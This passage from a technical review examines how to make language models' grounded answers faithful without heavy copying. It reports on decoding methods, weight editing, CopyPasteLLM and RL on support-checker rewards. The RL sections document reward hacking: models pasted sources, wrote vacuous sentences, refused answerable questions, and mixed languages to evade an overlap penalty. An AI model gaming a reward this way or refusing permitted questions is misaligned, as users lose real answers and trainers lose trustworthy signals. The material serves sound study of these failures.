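| Similarity to the source | 60.9 | 57.4 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

An earlier method, context-aware decoding, uses the same two sets of scores but subtracts those computed without the source. In this comparison, it corresponds to setting $w$ to 2. The subtraction strengthens whatever the source made more likely, which helps with faithfulness but produces the least varied and least creative replies in the table.

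Collaborative Decoding is about as faithful as context-aware decoding and as varied as nucleus sampling, but it scores no better than greedy decoding on creativity. The creativity score is coverage divided by the square root of density, so it falls when a reply copies in long runs. It is a rough guide at best. The shop's pasted answer gets a low score of 0.25, but the direct answer (0.35) also scores slightly below the invented one (0.37).

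Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the second step, the share of replies judged faithful fell to 85.5%, below greedy decoding, while creativity rose to 33.9. Without mixing in the scores from the conversation alone, faithfulness hardly changed but creativity fell to 27.3. The second step therefore accounts for most of the gain in faithfulness, and the mixing restores some of the naturalness that the second step removes.

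The difference was larger in human judgments than in the creativity score. Five annotators compared replies to 200 FaithDial conversations. They chose Collaborative Decoding as more natural 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding and 1.9 times as often as nucleus sampling. They chose it as more creative 5.5 times as often as context-aware decoding.

In one example, a user asked for Madonna's most famous songs, but the supplied text listed only albums. Context-aware decoding reproduced almost the whole passage, including dates. Nucleus sampling named songs that the passage didn't mention. Collaborative Decoding gave the four album titles in a chatty sentence and asked which song the user liked most. Its reply was friendly and faithful to the text, but it listed albums when the user had asked for songs.

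The choice of decoding method mattered less in larger models. Yang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with top-k sampling, which draws from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, in three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | Judged faithful with greedy decoding | With top-k sampling | With Collaborative Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 90.5% | 85.4% | 92.9% |
| 7 billion | 91.2% | 88.7% | 92.8% |
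| 14 billion | 91.9% | 91.6% | 92.6% |

The gain over greedy decoding shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.7. Today's leading models are far larger, so a builder using one may see little benefit. Many commercial services also don't provide the scores the method needs. The experiments used hand-picked passages, but if a search step chose them, the system would sometimes pull the reply toward the wrong passage.

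Context-aware decoding can also damage the text if its strength is too high. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) tested it at a strength of 2 (equivalent to $w = 3$) on passages in which one name had been swapped for another, to see whether the model would use the planted name. Between a fifth and a quarter of the apparent successes contained the planted name inside mangled text. A test that only searches for the name would miss this, so a builder has to read some of the output.

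Later methods are designed to adjust the model's predictions only where this helps. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) compares the fixed strength of context-aware decoding with AdaCAD, which sets the strength from the divergence between predictions made with and without the source. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) treats a small divergence as a sign that the source makes no difference to the next token. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) promotes tokens that are probable given the retrieved documents, instead of suppressing those that are probable without them.

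### Adding and subtracting weights

Another approach changes the model once, so it needs no extra computation each time it writes. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tried this on versions of Flan-T5 with 250 million and 780 million parameters. These models are tiny by today's standards, but the paper is an early attempt to control invention and copying separately.

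The method first trains a model on ordinary conversations, then trains one copy of it further on hallucinated replies and another on abstractive replies. The change in each copy's weights approximates what it learned from those replies. Subtracting the first change from the original model's weights should discourage invention, and adding the second should encourage rewording.

Annotators had already marked the hallucinated replies in one dataset. For the others, the researchers created them by pairing replies with documents from unrelated conversations, which did not support them. To find abstractive replies, they took the third of the training data with the lowest density and kept the replies with high coverage. These replies share only short runs of words with the source, but they use many of its words, which makes them less likely to contain inventions.

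Subtracting the same proportion of every change would also disturb weights that the model needs for ordinary replies. Elastic Weight Removal therefore gives each weight its own importance. For a single weight, the formula is

$$\theta' = \frac{\lambda_0 f_0 \theta_0 - \lambda_1 f_1 \tau_1 + \lambda_2 f_2 \tau_2}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original value, $\tau_1$ is the change from training on hallucinated replies and $\tau_2$ the change from training on abstractive ones. Each $f$ is an estimate of Fisher information, which measures how much the predictions shift when the weight changes slightly. The builder sets the strengths $\lambda$.

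Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and training on hallucinated replies raises it to 0.60, so $\tau_1$ is 0.10. Suppose also that $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are both 1 and the abstractive part is left out. If the weight is 99 times as important for ordinary replies as for hallucinated ones, it ends at 0.494, close to its original value. If it is equally important for both, it drops to 0.20. That drop of 0.30 is three times the change that training made, so a builder has to choose the strengths with care.

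Raising $\lambda_1$ reduced hallucination but increased copying. On Wizard of Wikipedia, subtraction alone lowered the small model's hallucination score from 24.3 to 18.1 and raised its density from 12.4 to 13.5. With $\lambda_1$ fixed, raising $\lambda_2$ reduced the copying again but made the answers somewhat less faithful. For a range of settings, the model did better than the original on both measures. A builder can search for that range without retraining, because each new setting takes only some arithmetic.

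Human ratings were less encouraging. Three annotators judged 218 examples from Wizard of Wikipedia and DSTC9, a set of customer-service conversations based on FAQs. They rated how cooperative each reply was with the user, from 1 to 3. The shares of reworded replies below are calculated from average ratings on a two-point scale.

| System | Dataset | Fully supported | Reworded | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
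| Original Flan-T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 72.3% | 19% | 1.74 |
| Both changes | Wizard of Wikipedia | 75.1% | 25% | 1.62 |
| Subtraction plus control tokens | Wizard of Wikipedia | 96.8% | 8% | 1.50 |
| Original Flan-T5 | DSTC9 | 89.7% | 71% | 2.83 |
| Both changes | DSTC9 | 94.7% | 49% | 2.41 |
| Subtraction plus control tokens | DSTC9 | 98.0% | 36% | 2.50 |

With both changes, the model improved on support and rewording on Wizard of Wikipedia, though the gain in support was not statistically significant. On DSTC9, support improved but rewording fell. Daheim and colleagues suspect that the drop came from how they chose abstractive examples. Replies in DSTC9 often end with a follow-up question, which lowers the density of the whole reply even if the rest is copied.

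Cooperation fell on both datasets, even where rewording increased. The two strengths control unsupported claims and long runs of copied words, but a reply can avoid both and still fail to resolve the user's question, as the shop's paraphrased answer does.

### Training a model to copy

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, trains models to copy, while most methods treat copying as a side effect to limit. Its CopyPasteLLM models learned from only 365 questions paired with passages.

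For each question, DeepSeek-V3 wrote six answers, three with the copying prompts and three with ordinary ones. The researchers filtered them for support, copying, relevance and fluency, and a judge model compared the rest in pairs. The best copied response became the chosen one for DPO, with the correct answer added to the end if it was known. The researchers added a wrong answer to the other copied responses and used them, along with the ordinary ones, as the rejected responses. Each question yielded about five preference pairs.

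The main test was FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that contradict established facts. The correct choice is the one that follows from the passage, even though it is false in the real world.

| Base model | CopyPasteLLM | Best competing method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% | 80.2% (DPO on 18,000 examples) | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.3% | 77.1% (DPO on 18,000 examples) | 12.2 |
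| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 68.1% (a decoding method) | 24.5 |

These gains somewhat overstate the method's advantage. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval. The researchers excluded these from the test, but the model had still trained on the same kind of question, while the competing DPO method had trained on a different dataset, ConFiQA. The largest gain was also for Llama-3.1-8B, where the comparison included no other trained method.

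ConFiQA is a fairer test because CopyPasteLLM wasn't trained on it. With Llama-3-8B, CopyPasteLLM beat the best other method not trained on ConFiQA by 5 to 9 points across three sets of questions. On passages that were true, average accuracy over three base models also rose, from 90.3% to 95.7%. Training on the small set therefore improved the models' use of passages beyond the data they trained on.

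When the researchers left the known answers out of the training responses, accuracy on ConFiQA dropped sharply, often to near that of the untrained model. Training without the copied responses also lowered accuracy. The models seem to need both copied evidence and practice in committing to the conclusion it supports.

To find out why the training worked, the researchers had each model answer with and without the passage and looked at the most probable tokens at each step of the answer. They counted tokens found in the passage as evidence of reliance on it, and tokens from the answer written without the passage as learned knowledge. CopyPasteLLM relied more on the passage than its base model did, started doing so earlier in the answer, and relied less on learned knowledge.

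The models' internal states linked to the passage looked much the same before and after training, while those linked to learned knowledge had shifted. From this, the researchers conclude that training reduced the models' confidence in what they already knew and didn't improve their reading of the passage.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A model that copies more will produce more tokens from the passage whatever the cause, so the first result partly shows only that the training had its intended effect. The second comes from two-dimensional plots of states with thousands of dimensions, and such plots can distort distances. A more direct test would be to restore the old states and check whether the model starts inventing things again.

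### Copying as evidence for the reader

The researchers argue that copying, besides improving accuracy, provides direct evidence that an answer is faithful, because the answer contains the source's own words. No separate citation system is then needed. They have medicine in mind, where a doctor may know little about a rare disease and a patient may have nobody to ask. Reader studies support part of the argument, since people check quotations faster than rewordings.

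But readers can only use copied text as evidence if they can see which words are copied. CopyPasteLLM isn't trained to put copied words in quotation marks, and it mixes them with other words. In step-by-step answers, median coverage was 84%, compared with 55% for an ordinary prompt, and median density was 10.5, compared with 2.7. Unless software highlights the matches, readers have to search the source to find out which words came from it.

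Pham and colleagues object that support for a copied sentence doesn't show whether the model can support a sentence it writes itself. This matters most when no passage states the answer outright. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, CopyPasteLLM raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.8% to 84.6% where experts had readily agreed on what the text showed. Where they had first disagreed, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. The researchers suggest that the passages in the disputed cases may contain no fragment that settles the question.

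The tests are also weak evidence of how readers would find the text. Accuracy on FaithEval depends only on the single letter the model outputs, so a stilted explanation and a clear one would earn the same mark. The paper reports no ratings from human readers. It measures fluency by GPT-2's perplexity and relevance by the answer's similarity to the question, and an answer that pastes the refund policy could do well on both.

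A high score on FaithEval isn't always desirable, either. GPT-4o scored 47.5% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.5%, so the test measures how readily a model follows a passage more than its general ability. The shop wants a model that follows the passage, because refunds depend on the shop's own policy. A health service that retrieves pages from the open web would want a model to warn the user when a page contradicts well-established medicine.

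A builder who wants direct answers could keep the training procedure and change the preference pairs, choosing "No, sorry. Since you've opened the headphones..." over the pasted policy. People or a carefully tested judge would have to choose the preferred answers. Using support scores alone would encourage copying, since DPO on such scores raised one model's copy share from 38.8% to 53.4% in experiments by Pham and colleagues.

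## Training on a support score and what each added penalty breaks

GRPO lets a builder train a model directly on a support checker's scores, without collecting preference pairs. In the simplest version, the reward $R$ is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepts, so an answer with four accepted sentences out of five earns 0.8. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model copied those sentences from a source or wrote them itself, or on whether they answer the question.

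### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues separate the part of this reward that comes from copied sentences from the part that comes from authored ones. Suppose an answer has $n_c$ copied sentences, of which the checker accepts a share $s_c$, and $n_a$ authored sentences, of which it accepts a share $s_a$. Then

$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n_c + n_a}$$

If $\rho$ is the copied share of the answer's sentences, $n_c/(n_c+n_a)$, this becomes

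$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If the two acceptance rates stay the same, the reward rises linearly as the model copies more, with slope $s_c - s_a$.

On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker accepted 95.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's copied sentences and 84.7% of its authored ones. At those rates, an answer with no copied sentences scores 0.847 on average, one with two-fifths of its sentences copied scores 0.891, and a fully copied one scores 0.958. In a five-sentence answer, replacing one authored sentence with a copied one adds about 0.022. On ELI5, where the acceptance rates differ by 21 points, the same replacement adds 0.042.

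GRPO can turn even gains that look this small into large advantages when a group's answers have similar scores. Even without training, the copy share rose for every model and every set of questions when Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight sampled answers to each question.

A model can also raise the reward honestly, by making its own sentences more reliable, which increases $s_a$. But there are several easier ways besides copying. A three-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence earns 0.67. Deleting that sentence raises the reward to 1, and adding a vacuous one instead, such as "You have opened the headphones," raises it to 0.75. Replacing the answer with a refusal also earns 1 if the checker accepts the refusal. A model can learn which kinds of sentence the checker tends to reject and stop writing them, though cutting sentences at random wouldn't raise the reward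 on average.

### What the reward teaches on its own

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, first with this reward alone and then with common defences added. They also tried DPO on pairs of answers ranked by the same reward. The table gives the results on ASQA's test questions, in percent except for length. Exact match is the share of known short answers that appear in the response, and the vacuous column is the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous.

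| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO alone | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
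| DPO on pairs that copy equally | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

With GRPO alone, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. The answers got shorter within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the halfway point. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no authored sentence.

Copying can't explain the whole rise. At the acceptance rate above, even a model that copied every sentence would have averaged 95.8, not 98.9. The rest presumably came from writing less, since a 14-word answer has room for about one sentence and the model can choose a safe one. That also explains part of the fall in exact match, because such a short answer can't contain many facts.

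After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B's answers were even emptier. Its reward was 99.8%, but its exact match was 0.5%. Its answers averaged fewer than eight words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its copy share had fallen from 45.5% to 4.6%, which would look like an improvement if copying were the only concern. A second checker, which wasn't used in training, wouldn't have revealed the problem either. It accepted 99.8% of the model's authored sentences, and was right to do so because they were true.

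### What a KL penalty changes

The KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ kept Qwen3.5-9B's copy share almost unchanged. But the answers became 18% shorter, more of the model's own sentences were vacuous, and refusals more than doubled.

In theory, the policy that best balances the reward against this penalty gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

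With $\beta$ at 0.04, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 12. Doubling $\beta$ reduces the factor to about 3.5. No value of $\beta$ reverses the preference, so Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would only weaken the shortcut along with everything else the model learns from the reward. They didn't test larger values, and real training won't match these factors exactly because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, but it still seems right that a larger $\beta$ would weaken the preference without reversing it.

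### What a copy penalty changes

The obvious remedy for copying is to subtract something for it. With $c$ for the answer's copy share, the new reward is

$$R - \lambda c$$

Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the gap $s_c - s_a$ in each model's own samples, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B on the training questions, so on average a copied sentence should earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

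The example below compares four replies to the headphone customer. The acceptance rates for the pasted and direct answers are roughly those of Qwen3.5-9B's copied and authored sentences on ASQA, and the other two rates are invented. The penalty is 0.11 times the copy share, to match the gap between the pasted and direct rates.

| Reply | Average reward without the penalty | Copy share | Average reward with it |
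|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted policy | 0.96 | 1 | 0.85 |
| "You have opened the headphones." | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| "The policy does not answer this question." | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Direct answer | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

The penalty works on the pasted policy, moving it from the top to the bottom. But the direct answer is still at the bottom too, because the penalty doesn't lower the scores of the two useless replies. Doubling the penalty would lower the pasted policy's score to 0.74 and leave the other three unchanged.

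The support checker must have accepted most of the refusals, because the average reward reached 92% when nearly two-thirds of the answers were refusals. The prompt also told the model to say so if the passages lacked the answer, so declining was an option from the start.

DPO avoided the refusals but increased copying. The researchers then kept only pairs whose two answers had almost the same copy share, within 0.02, and about the same number of sentences, but copying still rose to 44.9%. A likely reason is that the checker also gives higher scores to close paraphrases. If the winning answer in each pair follows the passages more closely in ways that a five-word match can't detect, the model learns to do the same, and some of its sentences become exact copies.

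### The two penalties on other models

Each of these results comes from a single training run, so any one of them could be a fluke, but the wider pattern is less likely to be. Pham and colleagues tried both penalties on four models and tested each on five sets of questions, and about nine in ten combinations had at least one shortcut. They counted a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than three points, or if answers fell below 85% of their original length.

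Each cell below gives the average for the starting model, then with the KL penalty, then with the copy penalty.

| Model | Copy share (%) | Refusals (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1 / 27.2 / 6.2 | 4.9 / 23.3 / 79.7 | 2.17 / 2.03 / 1.22 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.8 / 22.7 / 19.7 | 5.3 / 43.9 / 28.1 | 2.16 / 1.59 / 2.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 / 41.3 / 15.5 | 4.7 / 4.0 / 7.0 | 1.06 / 1.10 / 1.41 |
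| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 / 49.4 / 18.9 | 4.3 / 3.2 / 7.5 | 0.93 / 0.89 / 1.23 |

The Qwen models mostly learned to decline to answer. The Llama models copied more under the KL penalty. Under the copy penalty, they wrote shorter answers but more supported sentences of their own, even after a rough deduction for vacuous ones. The copy penalty also lowered exact match on ASQA by 7 points for the larger Llama model and 9 for the smaller.

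Some of the refusals were also justified. According to a judge model, the passages didn't contain the answer in 79% of refusals after training with the KL penalty. But after training with the copy penalty, the passages answered the question at least in part in 47% of refusals. For example, one user asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and the passage said that the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery. Qwen3.5-4B refused to answer after training with either penalty.

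The copy penalty can also make a sentence worse without causing a refusal. Asked what kind of series *Game of Thrones* is, the Llama-3.2-3B model trained with the KL penalty answered, "Game of Thrones is a fantasy series." This counts as copied because its first five words also appear in a retrieved passage about a board game. The version trained with the copy penalty avoided the match by answering, "The series is a fantasy series," which tells the reader even less.

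Both penalties lowered the error rate of authored sentences. On Qwen3.5-9B, the copy penalty cut it from 4.7% to 0.9%, but this means little because the model declines four questions in five. Two judge models compared whole answers and more often chose those of the untrained models. With a tie counted as half a win, models trained with the KL penalty won about 43% of the comparisons, and those trained with the copy penalty won 31% to 35%.

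### Four rounds of penalties at an insurance company

A commercial team went through much the same sequence with far larger models. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes INS-S1, a family of Chinese insurance models with 32 and 235 billion parameters from the financial-technology company Ant Group. An invented policy term could expose an insurer to legal claims, so the team based a reward on scores from HHEM, Vectara's support checker. They then added a penalty each time they noticed the model exploiting the reward.

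| Version | Added to the reward | Problem that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A penalty for unsupported content, based on HHEM | The model copied the prompt word for word |
| 2 | A penalty for too many shared word sequences | It mixed Chinese and English |
| 3 | A rule to keep to one language | It fell into repetitive structures |
| 4 | A penalty for repetitive patterns | None reported |

Mixing languages gets around an overlap check. "Opened artículos are exchanged for store crédito only" is just the shop's policy with two words in Spanish, but it has no five-word match with the policy, so its copy share is zero. The model could have learned this without any planning. If a few sampled answers happened to contain foreign words and escaped the penalty, training would have made such answers more likely.

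Zhu and colleagues give no separate figures for the four versions, so readers can't tell how bad each problem was or what each fix made worse. For the final 32-billion-parameter model, they report that HHEM found hallucinations in 0.6% of outputs, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, the model they started from. Since HHEM also supplied the reward, the 0.6% figure partly measures how well the training optimized that reward.

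People's ratings are better evidence. In a blind test on real customer questions, the larger INS-S1 model was factual in 92.5% of its answers and won or tied 59.3% of comparisons. A similarly sized Qwen model with business fine-tuning scored 89.6% and 50.4%. These differences can't be attributed to the penalties alone, because the two systems also had different training data and INS-S1's reward also included a judge model's scores for mechanical copying and "robotic tone".

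### Lost detail and irrelevant facts

Researchers had noticed the loss of information before anyone documented this kind of copying. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of the BBC articles in XSum. Their reward combined the probability that the article entails the summary with a KL term:

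$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}) + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

A larger $\alpha$ holds the model closer to where it started. The table compares two settings for a model with 11 billion parameters. (The sampling temperature differed between them too.)

| Measure | Starting model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the checker accepted | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
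| Average length | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covered the important points, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |

With the weaker KL term, the summaries became nearly a fifth shorter. The researchers looked at 60 edits that had changed the checker's verdict during training with the stronger term. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a time or a place. In 13, it had replaced a specific phrase with a vaguer one, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, degenerated completely and cut its summaries to half the length of the references.

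But people preferred the larger model's shorter summaries, finding them more faithful, more concise and better at covering what mattered. This is probably because many of the lost details had been unsupported. Copying also barely increased. XSum articles come without their opening sentence, so they seldom contain a sentence that sums up the whole story and would be worth copying.

The gap between the checker and the human raters is more worrying. With the weaker KL term, the checker accepted 94.7% of the summaries, but people found only 56.6% of them supported. Most of the 39 rejected summaries that Roit and colleagues examined contained a small addition, such as a job title that isn't in the article. The checker had accepted most of these, and training can't remove errors that the checker doesn't detect.

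The same thing happens when a model answers from memory and a checker compares its claims with web search results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on a reward with three terms:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu b$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims, so the first term is roughly the share of claims that are supported. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, $b$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise.

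| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and the judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding a term for detail stopped the model from writing less, but the model then padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model called him an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Including the judge's preference largely fixed this, but giving detail more weight brought the padding back.

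That fix may be fragile. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model on this reward and found that the reward still rose with the number of irrelevant claims, because the support term outweighed the judge's preference. But they ran only a tenth of the original training steps, and their model made irrelevant claims in just 36% of its biographies, at the low end of the range for the models that wrote at length. So the reward favours padding, but their experiment doesn't show that training on it produced more padding.

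### Why closing one shortcut opens another

A penalty lowers the score of answers that have a particular feature, such as long word-for-word matches. It doesn't change how the other answers rank, and training then favors the best-scoring of them. In the shop example, that answer was a sentence telling the customer that they had opened the headphones. The penalty works as intended only if the best-scoring answer without the feature is a good one, and a support score doesn't ensure that.

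GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, so a shortcut has to start as something the model writes occasionally. Its frequency before training is not a reliable guide to its frequency afterward. Llama-3.1-8B declined 7.8% of ELI5 questions before training and 12.1% after training with the copy penalty, while Qwen3.5-9B went from 4.3% to 95.4%. Pham and colleagues don't explain the difference.

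A builder therefore has to track copying, length, vacuous sentences and refusals together, because each of them looked fine in at least one of the failed runs. Tracking all four still wouldn't have caught the mixed languages in INS-S1, which somebody noticed by reading the answers. Adding penalties one at a time can work if the team keeps reading answers and there turn out to be few shortcuts. The alternatives are to change how the support and copying terms combine, or to credit individual sentences instead of whole answers.

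## Combining a support term and a copying term so that neither takes over

Suppose a model samples four answers to one question, and the answers that copy more also score higher on support, as in the experiments of Pham and colleagues. The last three columns give each answer's support score minus a weight times its copy share.

| Answer | Support | Copy share | Score at weight 0.05 | At weight 0.1 | At weight 1 |
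|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.895 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.905 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.915 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.96 | 0.7 | 0.925 | 0.89 | 0.26 |

With a weight of 1 on the copying term, the ranking depends only on copying, and A wins although it has the least support. At 0.05, the ranking depends only on support, and D wins although most of it is copied. At 0.1, all four answers tie, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO.

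No weight puts B or C first. Each step down the table adds 0.2 to the copy share $c$ and 0.02 to support, so support is $0.89 + 0.1c$ and the score at weight $\lambda$ is

$$0.89 + (0.1 - \lambda)\,c$$

This is a straight line, which is highest at one end or the other unless it is flat.

GRPO makes the change abrupt. At weights of 0 and 0.09, the advantages from A to D are the same (−1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34), because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. At 0.11 and 1, the same numbers appear in reverse order. A builder who found the penalty too harsh at 1 and cut the weight to 0.11 would change nothing for this group. At 0.1, the four rewards are equal, so tiny scoring errors determine the advantages. If the checker scores D just 0.001 too high, D's advantage becomes +1.73.

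The penalty on copying balances the support term when its weight equals the gap in support between copied and authored text. Pham and colleagues set the weight to this gap, which ranged from 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.123 for Llama-3.2-3B. The gap also differs between kinds of question. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 0.025 on ClapNQ (questions that come with a single passage), 0.043 on RAGTruth, 0.111 on ASQA and 0.209 on ELI5. With a weight of 0.071, copying would still raise the combined score on the last two but lower it on the first two. The gap can also narrow during training as the model's own sentences become more reliable, so a weight that balances the terms at the start may later be too high.

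A linear penalty can favour a middle answer if support levels off as copying increases. With support of 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97 and a weight of 0.15, B would have the highest score, 0.895. But the builder would have to know how support changes with copying, which probably varies between questions.

### Penalising only the excess

A threshold is less delicate. The builder decides how much copying is acceptable, say 0.4, and penalises only what goes beyond it:

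$$\text{support} - 0.3 \times \max(0,\ c - 0.4)$$

The four scores become 0.90, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.87. B wins, and the advantages are 0, +1.07, +0.53 and −1.60.

Below the threshold of 0.4, the score still rises by 0.1 per unit of copy share. Above it, the rate is 0.1 minus the weight of 0.3, or -0.2, so more copying lowers the score. The score peaks at a copy share of 0.4 for any weight above 0.1. (No answer in this group has a copy share of exactly 0.4, so C wins for weights between 0.1 and 0.2 and B wins for higher weights.) The weight only needs to be clearly above the gap, and 0.3 is above even the gap on ELI5.

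The weight can still be too large. At a weight of 5, D's score falls to −0.54, and the advantages of A and B become +0.79 and +0.83. Training then pushes the model away from heavy copying but barely distinguishes between the two allowed answers, even though B has more support.

The builder should base the threshold on answers they would be happy to see. For the shop, that might be the direct answer followed by "Our policy says, 'Opened items are exchanged for store credit only.'" Of its 30 words, 8 are copied, so its copy share is 0.27 and it incurs no penalty. But "No. Opened items are exchanged for store credit only" copies 8 of its 9 words and is penalized 0.15, though it would serve the customer quite well. Short answers may need a threshold set as a number of copied words instead of a share. Exempting marked quotations would also work if their length is limited. Otherwise, the model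 could put the whole policy in quotation marks.

A threshold resolves only the trade-off between support and copying. The vacuous sentences and refusals that became more common under Pham and colleagues' linear penalty would score just as well with a threshold.

### The term that varies most

The weights are only half of what decides which term controls a GRPO update. If $s_i$ is an answer's support and $p_i$ its copying term, its advantage is

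$$A_i = \frac{(s_i - \bar{s}) - \lambda\,(p_i - \bar{p})}{\text{std}(s - \lambda p)}$$

where the bars are averages over the group. Each term therefore counts in proportion to its weight times how much it varies within the group. In the four-answer example, support has a standard deviation of 0.022 and copy share one of 0.22. At equal weights, copying has ten times the influence. A term's average level doesn't matter at all, and a bonus that every answer earns has no effect, however large it is.

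Even a term with a tiny weight can take over when the other term stops varying. Suppose all four answers have perfect support and the same copy shares as before. At a weight of 0.05, their rewards run from 0.995 down to 0.965, and GRPO turns these into advantages from +1.34 to −1.34. Late in training, when most answers score close to 1 on support, a copying penalty that was meant to be small may control most updates. The average reward doesn't show this, so the spread of each weighted term within groups is worth recording throughout training.

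In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the effect to train a medical language model to interview patients. A turn with a serious fault such as repetition keeps about a tenth of its reward, while a turn with rigid phrasing keeps about nine tenths. At first, the rewards within a group vary so much that the milder penalty hardly matters. As the model improves and the rewards become more alike, the milder penalty begins to influence training, so the model learns to fix serious faults first and style later.

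That order makes sense for phrasing but could be a problem for copying. Under GRPO alone, Pham and colleagues' model was copying heavily well before training ended, so if a penalty only takes effect late, the model would already have learned to copy.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, deal with unequal variation directly. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes a separate advantage for each reward $k$ and then adds them:

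$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A second normalisation, across all the questions in the training batch, stops the total from growing as the builder adds rewards.

The motivating example for GDPO has two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. When one answer earns neither reward, ordinary GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, whether the other answer earns one reward or both. GDPO doubles these advantages to −1.41 and +1.41 when the other answer earns both.

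Applied to answers A to D with equal weights, the method gives these advantages (before the second normalisation, and rounded):

| Answer | Support | Linear copy term | Total | Copy term with threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | +1.34 | 0 | +0.82 | −0.53 |
| B | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.82 | +0.37 |
| C | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | +0.45 |
| D | +1.34 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.63 | −0.29 |

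With the linear term, all four answers tie again. The ranking still flips, but separate normalisation has moved the weight at which it flips from 0.1 to 1, which is easier to find because it no longer depends on the gap. The middle answers come first because of the threshold. C now beats B slightly, but B beats C if the copy term's weight rises above about 1.1.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples has the same problem. Three answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one measure and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally, although Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to preserve the differences that GRPO loses.

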